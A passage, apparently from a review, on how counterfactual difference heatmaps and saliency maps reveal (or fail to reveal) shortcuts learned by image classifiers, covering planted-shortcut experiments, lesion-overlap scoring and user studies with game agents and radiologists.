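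On hand X-rays with the tag, the saliency maps of the tag-reliant networks highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map of the tag, measured with SSIM, was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the four methods. But maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a normal network relied on the tag. The methods did not reliably reveal the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

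If the tag isn't in the image, a saliency map can't highlight it. The maps of normal and tag-reliant networks did differ on these images, and with three of the four methods they were only weakly similar. But seeing that two maps differ gives a user no reason to suspect a hospital tag. Some of the difference may also have nothing to do with the shortcut, so it would help to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

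In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad median. The only group to reject these classifiers, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on concepts the user names in advance.

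The maps may contain more information than people can see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, using pictures of simple shapes. They trained another network to distinguish the two groups using only their heatmaps, and tested it on 60 held-out networks. It was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. For images from the shortcut's class that did not contain the shortcut, it was right 84 to 90% of the time.

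The experiment also raises doubts about SSIM as a measure of heatmap similarity. In a simplified version with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts, while a perfect map scored 1. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their detector separately for each shortcut, on heatmaps from 70 networks with that shortcut and 70 without it. An auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't build such a training set.

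Counterfactual images have an advantage here because they can add something the original lacks. If an X-ray has no hospital tag but its counterfactual for the tagged class does, the reader can discover the shortcut without already suspecting it. Researchers have tried counterfactual methods on planted shortcuts of this kind. The advantage disappears if the generator can't draw the tag. If the shortcut is a blurred background, the heatmap might show only faint changes along many edges.

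The generator can also cause a false alarm. If it was trained on the same X-rays, in which only the youngest patients had tags, it can add a tag whenever it makes a patient look younger. Running the classifier on a hybrid image without the tag would show whether the classifier responded to the tag.

### Matching the map to the question

Some saliency maps disagree because they explain different things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanations in two ways. The first is whether a map explains why a model chose a class or why it chose that class over another. The second is whether the map explains a narrow class, such as "husky", or a broad group, such as "dog". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the model chose "dog" over "cat".

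A difference heatmap usually explains a choice between two classes, because the search for a counterfactual has a target class. When the search turns a husky into a shih-tzu, the breed changes but the animal is still a dog. The bright fur on the heatmap therefore doesn't show why the model recognised a dog, even if every change shown affected the output. The caption should name both the original class and the target class.

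Elisha and colleagues argue that most tests of saliency maps measure only the score of the predicted class. To test a map that explains a choice between classes $A$ and $B$, they black out the most salient pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and track the difference between the two classes' scores, $f_A - f_B$. For example, the probability of "husky" might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If "shih-tzu" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the removed pixels helped the model distinguish the two breeds. If "shih-tzu" stays at 0.1 and "wolf" rises instead, there is weaker evidence that they did, but a test of "husky" alone would give the same result in both cases. If a counterfactual image is available, the investigator can replace the salient pixels with those from the counterfactual instead of blacking them out.

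### What a changed output establishes

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual image by running the model on both the original and the edited copy and confirming that the outputs differ. This check doesn't require agreement on how to divide credit among pixels. A gradient also gives a testable prediction about the effect of a very small change, but a saliency map normally shows neither the changed image nor the new output.

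A counterfactual image can still show how a classifier responds to an edit, even when its heatmap fails some of the tests above. A CycleGAN trained without the classifier would make the same edit for every classifier, so its heatmap fails the weight-randomisation test completely. But if the edited X-ray changes one classifier's output and not another's, the auditor learns how those two classifiers respond to the edit. A reader who saw only the heatmap would miss this, because the information is in the outputs.

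The fact applies to one model, one pair of images and the edit as a whole, so it does not show whether the same change would affect the prediction for other patients. If removing the fluid flips the model's prediction for 90 of 100 positive X-rays, that is much better evidence of a general pattern than one example, provided the 100 were not chosen because the method worked on them.

A counterfactual that flips the classifier's decision may no longer do so once it is altered. Even saving the image can undo a flip that only just crossed the classifier's threshold, because saving rounds the pixels to whole grey levels. The investigator should run the model on the saved file that readers will see.

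## What the heatmaps have revealed about models

To test whether a difference heatmap shows what a model relies on, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Some add an artificial difference between classes to synthetic images, some train a classifier on a deliberate shortcut, and others compare the heatmap with an expert's outline of a lesion. Only the shortcut test comes close to establishing what the classifier uses, because the other two establish where the classes differ or where the disease is.

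### Squares hidden in noise

*Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* (Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues, 2017) tested VA-GAN on 10,000 synthetic images. Half were "healthy" images of blurred random noise. The other half, the "patients", had the same noise plus two squares, one in the centre and one in either the lower right or the upper left. Both kinds of patient had the same label, and the position of the off-centre square varied by up to 5 pixels in each direction.

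Each map's score is its normalised cross-correlation with the planted squares, which is 1 for a perfect match and does not depend on the map's overall brightness. The table also gives the scores from the second experiment, on brain scans. CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM. Additive perturbation searches directly for a small, smooth change to the pixels that lowers the classifier's output.

| Map | Planted squares | Alzheimer's scans |
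|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| CAM | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Additive perturbation | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| VA-GAN | 0.94 | 0.27 |

VA-GAN recovered the planted difference almost completely, but this doesn't make its map a better explanation of a classifier than a saliency map, because VA-GAN doesn't use a classifier. The central square is in every patient image, so a classifier can ignore the other square and still be right every time. A faithful map of that classifier would show only the central square. If the squares are the same size, the map would score about 0.7, losing points for omitting a square the classifier doesn't use.

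The saliency maps scored well below 0.7, so they had other faults too. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the gradient-based maps concentrated on the central square, mostly on its edges. CAM usually marked both squares, but only coarsely.

Additive perturbation is the method in the table closest to a difference heatmap of the classifier's own counterfactual. It scored lowest on the squares because it marked only edges, but the classifier may have needed only edges. Erasing one square at a time and rerunning the classifier would show which squares it used. Without that test, we can't tell which map was most faithful.

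### Brain scans before and after a diagnosis

For the brain scans, Baumgartner and colleagues had something close to a real counterfactual. They used 5,778 MRI scans of 1,288 people with either Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline that sometimes precedes Alzheimer's. VA-GAN learned to make the Alzheimer's scans look like scans of people with the milder condition.

Fifty people in the test set had progressed from impairment to Alzheimer's between two comparable scans. The team aligned each person's scans and subtracted one from the other to get an observed map of how that brain had changed. They then compared this map with the maps that VA-GAN and the other methods produced from the later scan alone.

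VA-GAN's maps were bright at the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and around the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. The temporal lobe was also bright in one person with more advanced disease. Earlier medical research had linked all these areas to Alzheimer's. The maps' correlation with the observed changes was only 0.27, though that was about twice the next best score. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is hard to draw conclusions from these figures, because the observed maps also reflect ageing, alignment errors and differences in brightness between scans.

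The gradient-based maps and additive perturbations were noisy and tended to mark only the hippocampus. The team suspects that the classifiers had learned to use the most predictive region and ignore the rest. If so, those maps correctly showed what the classifiers used, which is what an auditor would want to know. A neurologist studying Alzheimer's would want VA-GAN's map instead, because it correctly showed the effects of the disease.

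Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, selected about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods. They warn that researchers in such studies often choose a method without considering its caveats.

### Classifiers trained on a planted shortcut

A classifier that gets the right answer from the wrong cue is often called a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such classifiers in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, each with a copyright tag in the corner. In the most biased training set, the tag's opacity alone distinguished blond people from everyone else.

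Classifiers trained on the biased photographs were nearly perfect on validation images with the same bias. On test images where the cue and the hair were unrelated, accuracy fell to as low as 50%, which is no better than guessing. This drop is strong evidence, independent of any heatmap, that the classifier relied on the planted cue. In the published example, the counterfactual of a blond person blurred the tag but kept the hair blond, so the search had found the cue.

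*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows the original, the counterfactual and the pixel difference side by side for two smile counterfactuals. In one, the mouth changes so that the person smiles. In the other, the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque. The paper treats the second result only as a hint that the model may be using a shortcut, which is appropriate for a single image.

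Bender and colleagues also planted shortcuts that affect the whole image. One made the photograph up to 24 grey levels brighter or darker, and another shifted its colour towards or away from red. They argue that a saliency map cannot expose cues like these because it marks the entire image. Even when a saliency map highlights the copyright tag, the reader can't tell whether the classifier is responding to a faint tag or a strong one, whereas the counterfactual shows which way the tag changed. But Bender and colleagues concede that in their brightness example, it is not obvious from the counterfactual what changed.

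### Retraining as a check

The 2023 paper goes on to use the counterfactuals to repair the classifier, which also tests whether they had identified the problem. The procedure, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, has these steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each of several hundred images.
2. Ask a teacher whether the image now really belongs to the target class. The teacher can be a person or a second network trained on unbiased data.
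3. If it does, give the counterfactual the target label. If only the shortcut changed, keep the original label.
4. Add the counterfactuals to the training data, retrain the classifier, and repeat.

A photograph of a blond person with an altered tag would keep the label "blond", which teaches the classifier that the tag doesn't matter. After several rounds, the counterfactuals changed the person's hair colour instead of the tag. Accuracy on the unbiased test images rose towards the second network's 91%.

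Bender and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of bowel tissue. They selected training images in which haematoxylin, a common dye, stained cancer-associated tissue and healthy muscle at different strengths. The counterfactuals changed the strength of the dye, and retraining improved accuracy on images where dye strength and tissue type were unrelated. The team leaves open whether the retrained classifier's new strategy makes medical sense.

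An auditor normally has no unbiased test set, so the team also tried a substitute they call feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In their experiments, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased images, but ordinary validation accuracy did not, because the validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images.

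### When the counterfactual misses the shortcut

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) used retraining to compare their own counterfactual method, SCE, with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on planted shortcuts. SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating an earlier change. A simulated user who knew the true classes labelled the counterfactuals for retraining.

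The table gives the *gain*, the percentage of the classifier's errors that disappeared after retraining:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{before}}}.$$

For example, if accuracy on unbiased images rises from 60% to 80%, the classifier makes half as many errors, so the gain is 50%. A negative gain means the classifier got worse.

| Task and planted shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
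|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, copyright tag (ResNet-18) | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.25 | 69.6 |
| Smiles, copyright tag (vision transformer) | 16.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 30.9 |
| Brightness of a square, brightness of its background | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |
| Tumour tissue, hospital of origin | 7.0 | −3.8 | 16.3 | 22.0 |

DiME and FastDiME helped little with most of these shortcuts, even though they often flipped the classifier's output. On the ResNet trained with the copyright tag, DiME flipped 88.5% of the outputs. Bender and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate the classifier and ran the successful counterfactuals through it. Only 12.4% of DiME's flips also flipped the new network's output, compared with all of SCE's. Most of DiME's edits had apparently exploited quirks specific to the original classifier's weights, as adversarial examples do.

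In the images of squares, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but background brightness is correlated with it in the training images. The background covers many more pixels, so the classifier learned to use it. The paper measures how often each method's successful counterfactuals changed the background, as a percentage of how often they should have. This was 0% for DiME, 7% for FastDiME, 37% for ACE and 104% for SCE. A difference heatmap made with DiME would have misled an auditor about the classifier's reliance on the background.

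The test with the imitation network favours SCE, because SCE also searches on an imitation of the classifier. The gain is a fairer measure because it depends on whether retraining fixed the problem. Even so, SCE removed only 22% of the errors on tumour tissue, where all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Hospitals may differ in staining, scanners and tissue preparation at once, and if a counterfactual changes only one of these, the classifier could still use the others.

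### Changing the shortcut instead of the answer

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) reverse the usual procedure by editing the suspected shortcut and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. They show why with an example in which a SmoothGrad map and an ordinary difference heatmap both highlight the shortcut along with other areas, so an expert would have to guess which area matters.

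The researchers remove the pacemaker with their own method, FastDiME, steered by a separate network that they train to recognise pacemakers. They then run the classifier under audit on the X-ray with and without the pacemaker. To validate this test, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. The table gives the average absolute change in output after the shortcut was added or removed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

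| Task and suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change in output always grows with the bias in the training data, as expected, but it never falls to zero. Pacemakers don't help predict the label in balanced data, yet the output of the classifier trained on that data still changed by 0.12, probably because the generator also altered other parts of the X-ray. The change at the middle level of bias was 0.15, which is hardly higher, so an auditor who had only that number could not conclude much from it.

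The signed averages are more informative because accidental changes in opposite directions cancel. On average, removing a pacemaker lowered the output by 0.40 for the most biased heart classifier and by 0.14 for the one with intermediate bias, and raised it by 0.01 for the balanced one.

The direction of the edit also matters. Adding a chest drain raised the most biased lung classifier's output by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. An auditor who tried only removal would have seen little sign of the shortcut, which accounted for most of the classifier's apparent skill. Its AUC was 0.98 on test images with the same bias and 0.65 on balanced ones.

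Weng and colleagues note that a gap like this shows that something correlated with the label has misled the classifier, but not what that something is. If pacemakers and text markers usually appear together, the gap would be the same whichever the classifier used. Editing only the pacemaker can distinguish between the two, provided the generator leaves the text alone. But the generator may have learned that pacemakers go with disease, and remove signs of the disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, the team used only patients with the disease to train the network that recognises pacemakers, so that "no pacemaker" would not also mean "healthy".

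This test works only for a shortcut that someone already suspects. A difference heatmap can reveal possible shortcuts to test, so the two methods are useful together.

### Comparing a heatmap with a lesion outline

Many studies score a heatmap by how well it matches a lesion that an expert has outlined. They first apply a threshold to turn the heatmap into a mask $A$, and then compare it with the outlined area $B$. *Dice* and *intersection over union* (IoU) are the usual measures:

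$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Both scores are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* scores its change maps this way, setting each map's threshold from its peak value.

A high score requires that the classifier use the lesion and that the map show what the classifier uses. The table shows the overlap to expect in each case.

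| | Classifier uses the lesion | Classifier uses a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows what the classifier uses | High | Low |
| Map shows where the classes differ | High | High |

If a classifier detects tumours from a hospital's text marker, a faithful map should mark the text and miss the tumour. A map like VA-GAN's would mark the tumour whatever the classifier did, so it would score higher on overlap with the tumour while hiding the classifier's reliance on the text. An auditor can't tell from a low overlap score alone whether the classifier or the map is at fault.

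*Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared saliency maps with outlined lesions in 49 photographs of the retina that the classifier had correctly identified as diseased. The average Dice score was 0.126 for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. The paper describes this as limited overlap.

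*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) instead uses the overlap to test the model. If the brightest pixels of a Grad-CAM++ map don't touch any part of a tumour, it does not regard the prediction as causally valid. It avoids IoU because a classifier needs to recognise only part of a tumour to get the answer right. This argument is reasonable, but the conclusion about the model holds only if the map is faithful.

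Small lesions can also lead to low scores. If a lesion covers 2% of an image and the map marks 20% of the image, including the whole lesion, the Dice score is only 0.18. The lesions of diabetic retinopathy are often tiny, so a coarse map could not score well even if the classifier used only the lesions.

The choice of threshold can also inflate the score. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.384 for Grad-CAM++ on brain tumours, against 0.248 for Grad-CAM. These scores use whichever threshold made each image's heatmap best match the expert's outline. Nobody could choose a threshold this way for a new patient, so these are best-case figures.

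*endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing classifiers of colonoscopy images, scores random heatmaps and a plain blob in the centre of the frame alongside the real maps. Most studies would benefit from this kind of control. Doctors tend to point the camera at whatever they are examining, so a central blob may overlap with many lesions even though it contains no information about the classifier.

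### A counterfactual test on mammograms

*Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) applied a lesion test to a method based on counterfactual editing. The method trains a network to mark a small area of a mammogram where repainting with healthy tissue lowers the classifier's score for a mass. The network produces a mask rather than a map of pixel differences, but the mask also shows where an edit would change the classifier's output.

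They drew boxes around the marked areas and the outlined masses, and counted a mass as found if the boxes overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.125. (The paper has "at most", presumably an error.) By this measure, their method found 45% of the masses. Grad-CAM found 6% to 28%, depending on the threshold, and a plain gradient map found 25% to 30%.

Some of this advantage may come from the method's constraints on its maps rather than from the classifier. The method allows only compact, connected areas and limits their size, and the paper suggests a multiple of the average mass size as the limit. These constraints, which Grad-CAM did not have, make a map look roughly like a lesion and so more likely to match one.

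Lenis and colleagues also measured how repainting affected the classifier's AUC, which was 0.89 on the original mammograms. It did not change when they repainted healthy tissue, and it fell to 0.86 when they repainted diseased tissue. They take this as evidence that the classifier is sensitive to the diseased areas, which seems right, but the fall is small. If a classifier relied entirely on the masses, its AUC should drop to about 0.5 when all of them disappeared.

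Perhaps the randomly chosen patches covered only parts of the masses. The classifier may also have used a shortcut, such as differences in processing, because the mammograms with masses and the healthy ones came from two releases of a public collection. A good score on the outlined masses would not rule this out.

A better test of the heatmap would combine a lesion outline with a planted shortcut. A researcher could train a classifier to rely on a text marker in scans that also have outlined tumours, then swap the markers to confirm that it does. A good heatmap should then be bright at the marker and dark at the tumour.

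### Audits backed by further evidence

In an audit of a working classifier, nobody knows beforehand what the classifier relies on, so the conclusion depends on how the auditor follows up on the heatmap, for example by testing the classifier on new data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used saliency maps and images from a generator to examine classifiers that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They concluded that the classifiers relied more on confounding cues, such as text markers, than on signs of disease. The classifiers appeared accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

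The classifiers' failure in new hospitals supports the conclusion that they had learned shortcuts. It does not confirm that they relied on any particular cue, because hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment. To confirm that, an auditor has to change the cue itself, as Weng and colleagues did with pacemakers.

Narayanaswamy and co-workers (2020) studied a network that detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the central retina, from photographs of the eye. Counterfactual images suggested which features the network might be using. The team then trained a second classifier on those features to confirm that they carried the information needed for the diagnosis.

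If the second classifier does about as well as the first, the suspected features are sufficient for the task. This helps a doctor who wants to learn about the disease from the photographs. It is weaker evidence about which features the original network uses, because that network could have reached the same accuracy with different ones.

Evidence besides the heatmaps also supports two audits described earlier. Measurements of real synapse images support one, and the responses of three other classifiers to the edited images of bowel-cancer tissue support the other.

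### Audits that depend on interpretation

The 2023 work on planted shortcuts began with an unplanned shortcut in Bender and colleagues' network, which found ovarian follicles in microscope images of rat tissue and sorted them into two stages of growth. An expert tells the stages apart by counting the layers of granulosa cells around the egg. The team made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to the pixels. The maps did not show this strategy or what the network was doing instead.

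To turn an early follicle into a growing one, the counterfactual search enlarged it without adding any layers of cells. Bender and colleagues concluded that the classifier relied on size, which the saliency maps had not revealed.

The saliency maps and the counterfactuals can't be compared directly because they explain different networks. The saliency maps explained the original network, which finds follicles in a whole slide. To make counterfactuals, the team blacked out everything around each follicle and trained a separate classifier on the resulting images. That classifier may have relied on size even if the original network did not. Enlarging follicles on real slides and running the original network on them would show whether it relies on size.

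Retraining the separate classifier with 300 counterfactuals changed its behaviour. Its new counterfactuals tended to remove granulosa cells, which suggests that the diagnosis was right. But the team had no test set in which size and stage were unrelated, so they could not measure whether the classifier had improved.

Bender and colleagues also found possible shortcuts in ordinary face classifiers with no planted cue. SCE changed a smile classifier's output to "not smiling" in two ways. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other drew a dark outline around the face and left the smile unchanged. For a blond-hair classifier, some counterfactuals changed the hair colour and others made the face look more masculine or feminine. The second kind suggests that the classifier had learned a correlation between hair colour and gender in the photographs. The 2025 paper shows only a few examples,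 which can't establish how often the classifier depends on gender.

In a later audit of five classifiers for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, DeGrave and co-workers asked dermatologists to look at counterfactual images and name the medically meaningful features that had changed. Some were features dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others were undesirable, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Expert readers are especially useful for identifying a change such as colour balance, which has no location for a heatmap to mark.

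### Realistic lesions in retinal images

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) made counterfactuals for a classifier of diabetic retinopathy. Starting from a healthy retina, their diffusion model added what looked like small haemorrhages, microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and fatty deposits, all signs that an ophthalmologist would look for. Starting from a diseased retina, it could remove lesions or add more.

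Five ophthalmologists graded 20 real images and 20 counterfactuals as healthy or as having disease serious enough for a referral, to test whether the changes were medically meaningful. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals. The difference was not statistically significant, but 100 gradings of each kind are too few to rule out a substantial one. The team had also selected counterfactuals that more than five participants in an earlier test had mistaken for real photographs.

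The grading shows that the added lesions look like diabetic retinopathy to a doctor, but it is less certain that they show what the classifier relies on. When Ilanchezian and colleagues steered the diffusion model with the ordinary classifier alone, the lesions it added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. Clear lesions appeared only when they used a second, adversarially robust classifier, either alone or combined with the first. The difference maps in the paper show the same contrast.

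The robust classifier was also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy (which gives healthy and diseased images equal weight) of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary one. Because the method is based on DVCE, the earlier objection applies, and the second classifier may have shaped much of how the lesions look. The ordinary classifier did respond to the finished images, often with a confidence close to 1, but only hybrid images with single lesions pasted in would show which lesions it relied on.

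The penalty on the distance from the original also affected the heatmap. With a strong penalty, the diffusion model added a few small lesions. Weakening the penalty made the lesions larger, sharper and more numerous, and at the weakest setting the model also redrew some of the blood vessels. A reader who saw only the heatmap from that setting might conclude that the classifier uses blood vessels.

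### Heatmaps with no model to explain

Some recent medical heatmaps do not explain a model. *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* (Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues, 2025) uses written prompts to turn an abnormal chest X-ray into a normal-looking one and subtracts the two. It scores the generated images by their similarity to real ones, using FID and SSIM. Like VA-GAN's maps, the resulting heatmaps are not evidence about any classifier. The system's language model processes the prompts for the generator and is not audited. The audits of working models described above cover image classifiers, not vision-language models or the reward models used to train them.

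## Whether people read the heatmaps correctly

An accurate difference heatmap is little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Several teams have tested how well people interpret counterfactual images by showing them the images and asking about the model. Some questions had a right answer, such as which of two models was faulty. Others asked how confident or satisfied people felt, which is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of whether they understood the model.

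### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people without machine learning expertise to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. In the game, the player moves a green ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind three barriers and shoots at rows of aliens. One agent had learned to play normally. The team had hidden the ship from the other agent, so it could not see its own position.

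The researchers chose an agent that could not see its own ship because this flaw was hard to spot. The agent needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal one, but it ended up with almost the same average score. Other flaws were easier to notice. An agent that could see only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers.

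Each participant went through these steps:

1. Play the game for five minutes.
2. Watch a video of each agent playing, then say which agent was faulty and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. After a tutorial, examine 20 frames, ten from each agent in random order. Each frame appeared beside a counterfactual and a copy with the differences highlighted in blue. For each one, tick the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to.
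4. Look at a table and chart of these ticks, with the two agents shown separately.
5. Answer the questions from step 2 again.

Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw real game frames from a recording of 25 million. The team picked the frame most similar to the original in the agent's internal representation, among those where the agent chose a different action. Both groups saw highlights. The table shows how many of the 30 participants in each group gave each answer.

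| Counterfactuals | Correct agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated, after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Correct answers rose from 57% to 90% with generated counterfactuals, and 60% of the participants named the flaw. Correct answers fell from 63% to 47% with real frames, and 17% named the flaw.

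Because the same people answered twice, the change should be tested by comparing how many switched in each direction. The paper doesn't report these counts, but the totals limit what they could be. In the least favourable case, 13 people who saw generated counterfactuals switched to the correct agent and 3 switched away, which would still be statistically significant (p = 0.02). For the real frames, the fall could be due to chance, since p = 0.06 even in the most extreme case, where 5 people switched away from the correct agent and none switched to it.

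The paper says at one point that the real frames also significantly improved people's answers (p = 0.0009), but its own counts contradict this. A chi-squared test that uses the first set of answers as the expected counts gives almost exactly this p-value, mostly because "can't tell" rose from 2 to 7. If the paper used this test, the significant result reflects a change for the worse.

### A clue that never lit up

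To spot the flaw, participants had to notice that the ship stayed unhighlighted in frame after frame. The ship could move in the counterfactuals generated for the normal agent, and the highlights marked the move, but it never moved in those for the faulty agent.

Inferring that a model ignores something because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged is normally risky, since the model may still use it. The participants had a lot of help that an auditor with a single heatmap does not have. They saw ten counterfactuals for each agent, could compare the faulty agent with a normal one, and had a list of four objects that included the answer.

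The real frames hid the clue because they came from other moments in the game, when the ship was often somewhere else, even in the faulty agent's counterfactuals. The highlights correctly marked the ship's change in position, but that change had nothing to do with the agent's choice of action. Some real frames also had many more or fewer aliens than the original, or came from after the game had restarted.

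The real frames did worse even though they looked more realistic. In a separate study by Olson and colleagues, 30 people rated how real images looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated counterfactuals 4.00. But the counterfactuals stayed close to the original image, so people had fewer irrelevant differences to sort through.

In the tutorial, the highlights were described as showing "where the AI is looking for change to occur", which encouraged people to misread them, since subtraction shows only what the generator changed. The misreading led to the right answer in this experiment because the generator didn't change the one object the faulty agent could not see. The study therefore doesn't show that people can tell a change made by the generator from a change that affected the agent.

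### How much the highlights contributed

After each frame, participants said which part of the display they had used. Those who saw generated counterfactuals most often answered "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 answers), while those who saw real frames most often answered "highlights and changed state equally" (236 of 600). One participant described using the highlights to find what had changed and then the counterfactual to see how it had changed.

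These answers show what people thought they used. The highlights and the counterfactual always appeared together, so the study can't show how well people would have done with only one. The group with real frames also had highlights and did much worse, which suggests that highlights are only as useful as the counterfactual behind them.

The chart of ticks may have helped too. Someone who had ticked "ship" for seven of the normal agent's frames and none of the faulty agent's would see the answer in the chart, even if they hadn't noticed the pattern earlier. One participant said the bar graph had influenced them most. Another had suspected that the faulty agent could not see the barriers, until the chart showed that they had ticked "barriers" for almost every frame. Both groups saw a chart, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it may have raised the 90% figure.

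Olson and colleagues also set one of the generator's parameters, $\lambda$, to 100 for the faulty agent and 50 for most others, to make the changes in the faulty agent's pictures visible. This parameter controls how strongly training removes information about the agent's action from the encoded frame. The higher it is, the more the generator changes the picture when the user asks for a different action. Some participants may have noticed that one agent's pictures changed more than the other's. This alone would not have told them that the ship was the problem, but larger changes elsewhere would have made a motionless ship easier to notice.

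### Counterfactuals that did not change the action

In a later test, most of the counterfactuals made by this method did not produce the intended action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues ran the two Space Invaders agents on new counterfactuals from Olson's method in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which Olson co-wrote. The normal agent chose the intended action in 18% of cases and the faulty agent in 17%. Choosing at random among the six possible actions would succeed about 17% of the time.

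These figures may not apply to the 20 counterfactuals in the user study, because Olson and colleagues chose the alternative action that required the largest change in the internal representation. The agents also normally receive four consecutive frames, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the same counterfactual, which removes all movement. The copying can't fully explain the figures, though, because Huber and colleagues' own method succeeded in 70% and 53% of cases under the same conditions.

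The participants may therefore have reached the right conclusion from pictures that were mostly not true counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which was all this task required. People can learn from a pattern across many pictures that an agent ignores something, even if few of the pictures correctly explain a single decision.

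### Radiologists and false positives

Doctors need to know when a classifier is wrong. Cohen and colleagues asked two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, to judge 240 chest X-rays that a classifier had called positive for one of six findings, half of them falsely. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three saliency maps and once with an animated counterfactual and its difference heatmap, and rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

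Average confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the counterfactual and heatmap than with the saliency maps (p = 0.01). Confidence in false positives should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Cohen and colleagues say this raises concerns about overconfidence, although some of the X-rays counted as false positives may have been mislabelled.

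An explanation helps a radiologist catch errors only if it widens the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions. In this study the gap grew by 0.11 points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spreads as if all the ratings were independent, runs from about −0.07 to 0.29, so there may have been no improvement. The study also used only two radiologists, which is too few to represent the profession, and one of them has the same initials as a co-author.

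*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives more detail from the same experiment. The best results were for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. In some X-rays, the classifier had mistaken a port, a device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass. The counterfactual shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious. Counterfactuals ought to help in this way, but masses had only 40 ratings of each kind and were the best of six findings.

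The counterfactual can't expose every false positive this way. If a classifier mistakes a harmless shadow for disease and the generator smoothly removes the shadow, the animation looks much like one in which a real lesion is removed. The explanation may be accurate and still make the wrong diagnosis more convincing. The radiologist has to recognise without help from the heatmap that the shadow is harmless.

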